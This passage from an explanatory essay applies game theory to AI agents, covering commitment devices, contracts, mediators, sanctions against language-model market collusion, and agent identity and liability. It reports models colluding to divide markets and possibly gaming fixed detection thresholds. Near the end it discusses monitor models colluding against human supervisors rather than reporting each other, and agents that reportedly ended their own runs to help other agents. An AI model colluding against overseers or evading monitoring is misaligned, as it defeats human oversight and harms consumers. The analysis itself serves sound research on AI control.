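The devices depend on each other's text rather than each other's final choice, which avoids the contradictions that can arise when commitments depend on final choices. For example, if two shops each advertise that they will undercut the other's price by $50, no pair of prices fits both advertisements.

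The theorem covers unfair outcomes as well as fair ones. In the prisoner's dilemma above, each player can secure 1 by defecting. A could therefore submit a device that accepts only one lottery, in which both players cooperate a third of the time and, the rest of the time, A defects while B cooperates. A would get 4.33 on average and B would get 1. B gains nothing by refusing, because A's device would then defect. If B submits the same device with the roles reversed, the two devices don't match and both players get 1.

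Threats can do worse damage when carrying them out would also hurt the side that made them. In the earlier game between a leading developer and a follower, the leader's threat to drop its safety tests was empty, because both would get −5. An agent acting for the leader could make the threat credible by handing the decision to a program, and so raise the leader's payoff from 2 to 4. But if the follower had already bound itself to race, the program would still drop the tests, and both would get −5. Fast agents have a reason to commit before the other side does, and each may do so without knowing that the other has. Requiring every automatic commitment to be visible and to allow some time for withdrawal would reduce this danger, but it would also weaken useful promises.

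Commitment devices can also help when each side knows something the other doesn't. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* adds devices that reveal this information only under set conditions. For example, a buyer's agent could disclose the highest price it would pay only if the seller's program is bound to disclose its lowest price and split the difference.

### Contracts and mediators

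A contract can change agents' payoffs without fixing their moves. In *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022), one agent proposes payments that depend on what the agents do. The contract takes effect only if all the others accept, and the agents then choose their moves freely.

Suppose the contract says that an agent that defects must pay the other 2.5. If both defect, the payments cancel. The prisoner's dilemma becomes:

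| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 2.5, 2.5 |
| A defects | 2.5, 2.5 | 1, 1 |

Cooperating is now the dominant strategy. Both agents would sign, because they expect 3 each with the contract and 1 each without it.

Christoffersen and colleagues prove that with such contracts, every subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the agents the highest possible total payoff, under these conditions:

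- All agents can see the state of the game and what the others have done.
- Contracts can attach a payment to any action, large enough to outweigh any gain from it.
- Only one agent makes proposals.
- The payments happen automatically, so nobody can break the contract.

The agent that makes the proposal can keep the whole gain. In the example, it could ask for a signing fee of 2 and end with 5, while the other ends with 1, which is what it would get without a contract. Limits on fees would make the result fairer but might prevent some useful contracts. If several agents can make proposals, the theorem fails, because an agent may behave badly at first to improve its position for when another makes its offer.

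The researchers tested contracts on groups of two, four and eight agents that learned by trial and error in five games. In one, a line of slow cars blocks an ambulance that loses 100 points for every moment of delay, while each car loses only 1. The cars would never promise to hold back without compensation, but the ambulance can compensate them. Contracts produced higher total payoffs than selfish training or voluntary gifts in almost every case. In the prisoner's dilemma, the total reached its maximum for all three group sizes. In the more complex games, agents had to learn in two stages, first how to act under random contracts and then which contracts to propose and accept. They usually did at least as well as a single controller trained to run all of them. The exception was two agents gathering apples on a field so large that they rarely met and had little need of a contract.

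The researchers wrote the terms of each contract, and the agents chose only the size of the payment. In a real market, someone would also have to work out which action to pay for, and that may be harder than setting the amount.

Tewolde and colleagues compared contracts with other arrangements for language models. One was a mediator, a third party that publishes its plan and decides for any player who delegates to it. In the prisoner's dilemma, the mediator could cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect for a player that delegates alone. Delegating is then never worse than defecting, because it yields 3 instead of 1 if the other player also delegates, and the same payoff otherwise. Contracts and mediators produced the most cooperation. Cooperation that relied on repetition fell sharply when the models' partners varied. The arrangements worked better in a simulated population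 where more successful models spread, which suggests that competition between agents would not weaken them.

Both arrangements depend on an outside party. Contracts need someone who can observe the moves and transfer money, and mediation needs someone both sides trust to follow the published plan. In neither case does the outside party have to consider the effects on anyone else. For example, two sellers could keep prices high by signing the contract in the table with "defects" meaning "cuts its price". A court would refuse to enforce that contract, but an automatic payment program would still collect the penalty.

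### Sanctions for a whole group

When the agents' cooperation harms other people, the rules have to come from outside the group. Two papers published in January 2026 under the title *Institutional AI* propose a way to impose them. The first defines an institution as something that subtracts a sanction from an agent's payoff when the agent breaks a rule. If the sanction is certain and larger than the most any agent could gain by breaking the rule, no agent gains by being the only one to break it. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a sanction of more than 2 would be enough. This doesn't require the agents to have good intentions or the institution to have access to their inner workings.

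The rules are a public chart showing the states an agent can be in, such as active, warned, fined or suspended, and what moves it between them. One program, called the Oracle, checks public data for violations. Another, the Controller, applies only the penalties the chart allows and records each one in a log that nobody can alter. An agent that improves its conduct can return to good standing.

The companion paper, *Institutional AI*, applies this scheme to the earlier experiment in which two language models divided a market between them. As with inspections of developers, the sanction needed depends on the chance of detection. Suppose collusion raises an agent's profit from 1,000 to 1,200 a round. The first-level fine takes 35 per cent of the round's profit, or 420, so it deters collusion only if the Oracle detects the collusion at least 48 per cent of the time. Repeat offenders lose 75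 per cent, then 100 per cent.

The researchers used three models, alone and in pairs, and ran 90 simulated markets under each of three sets of rules. They scored market division from 0 (none) to 4 (severe).

| Rules | Average score | Markets with severe collusion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1 | 50% |
| A written ban in each agent's instructions | 3.0 | 44% |
| Monitoring and sanctions | 1.8 | 6% |

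The written ban had no reliable effect, and GPT-5 Mini colluded more with it than without it. The sanctions reduced collusion for every model and every pair. Deterrence alone does not explain the reduction, because the Controller still imposed 427 fines, nearly five per market, and 24 per cent of the markets ended with strong or severe collusion.

The experiment does not isolate the effect of the fines, because agents under the sanctions also received a notice each round describing their status and how to recover it, and no group received the notices alone. The Oracle also looked for the same signs of market division that the researchers used to score the results. An agent might learn to avoid those signs and keep prices high in some other way, and the paper acknowledges that agents could game fixed thresholds. The agents also could not leave the marketplace. Real sellers might move from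 a marketplace that fined them to one that did not, so such rules would work best if a government applied them to every marketplace.

### Identity, reputation and liability

Fines and bad reputations stop deterring an agent if it can take a new name. In the prisoner's dilemma above, if names are free and agents trust everyone with a clean record, an agent could get 5 a round by defecting under a new name each time, while an honest agent would get only 3.

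A deposit can keep agents from cheating and then returning under a new name. If each new name requires a deposit of at least 2, which the agent loses when it cheats, the agent gains nothing by cheating. If others detect only half of all cheating, the deposit has to be at least 4. A trial period can also work, in which others defect against any newcomer for two rounds before they trust it. An agent that cheats gets 5 in that round and 1 in each of the next two, while an honest agent gets 3 in all three. The agent gains nothing by cheating if its discount factor is at least 0.62. But every honest newcomer also loses 2 in each of its first two rounds, which protects established agents from competition.

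When an agent defects, the records must show whom it defected against and what that other agent had done before. Tewolde and colleagues explain that without this information, an agent that refuses to cooperate with a known cheat looks like a cheat itself. Punishing cheats then damages an agent's own reputation, so agents have a reason to leave the punishment to others.

Both *Institutional AI* papers draw on a Google DeepMind proposal for markets of agents. As *Institutional AI* describes it, each agent would have a permanent cryptographic identity, a kind of signature that nobody can forge, and its actions would go into a record that nobody can change. A signature can show that two messages were signed with the same key, but not that the same model wrote them, since the owner could have replaced the model or sold the key in between. An identity would therefore have to include the model's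 version and the main parts of its instructions, and others should treat an agent as partly new after a major change.

It would also have to lead to a person or company that can pay for any harm. Otherwise an owner could avoid paying damages by running the agent through a company with few assets. A deposit or compulsory insurance could ensure that there is money to pay victims.

The owner is usually the best party to hold liable first, because it chooses the model, writes the instructions and can switch the agent off. But the owner can't inspect the model's training. If many owners' agents fail in the same way under ordinary instructions, the provider is in a better position to fix the fault and should bear part of the cost. To divide liability when two owners' agents cause harm together, a court would need a record of what each agent saw and did. Otherwise, each owner could blame the other's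 agent.

### Agreements against outsiders

A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself defects against everyone else. Suppose agents meet at random, with 60 per cent running one company's program of this kind and 10 per cent running another's. If mutual cooperation gives each agent 3 points and mutual defection gives each 1, the larger company's agents average 2.2 points and the smaller company's 1.2, although the programs are equally good. Customers would have a reason to switch to the larger company, which would widen the gap. Programs that cooperate with any agent that provably reciprocates don't have this effect, but they are much harder to build.

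Other agreements harm people who take no part in them. Kalai and colleagues mention shops that promise to match any competitor's price. A shop then gains nothing by cutting its price, since its rivals will follow at once. Every shop can therefore charge the monopoly price, even though the promise sounds good for customers.

Duclaux and colleagues worry about the many plans for controlling AI that rely on one model to report another's misconduct. If each model is tempted to report and both would prefer that neither did, they face a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperation means collusion against their human supervisors. Duclaux and colleagues varied how much simulated programs knew about each other and found that more transparency increased both the amount of cooperation that an equilibrium could sustain and the amount that evolved. The researchers also cite reports that some of the OpenAI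 agents involved in the Hugging Face incident ended their own runs to obtain information for others.

Their programs were far simpler than language models, but the result suggests caution about requiring agents to be open with each other. The effect of openness depends on who can see the code. A regulator could inspect sellers' pricing programs while forbidding the sellers to show them to each other. A company that uses one model to monitor another could keep the details of each model's instructions from the other. This would be less effective if both were copies of the same model, because each could predict much of the other's behaviour without seeing its instructions.
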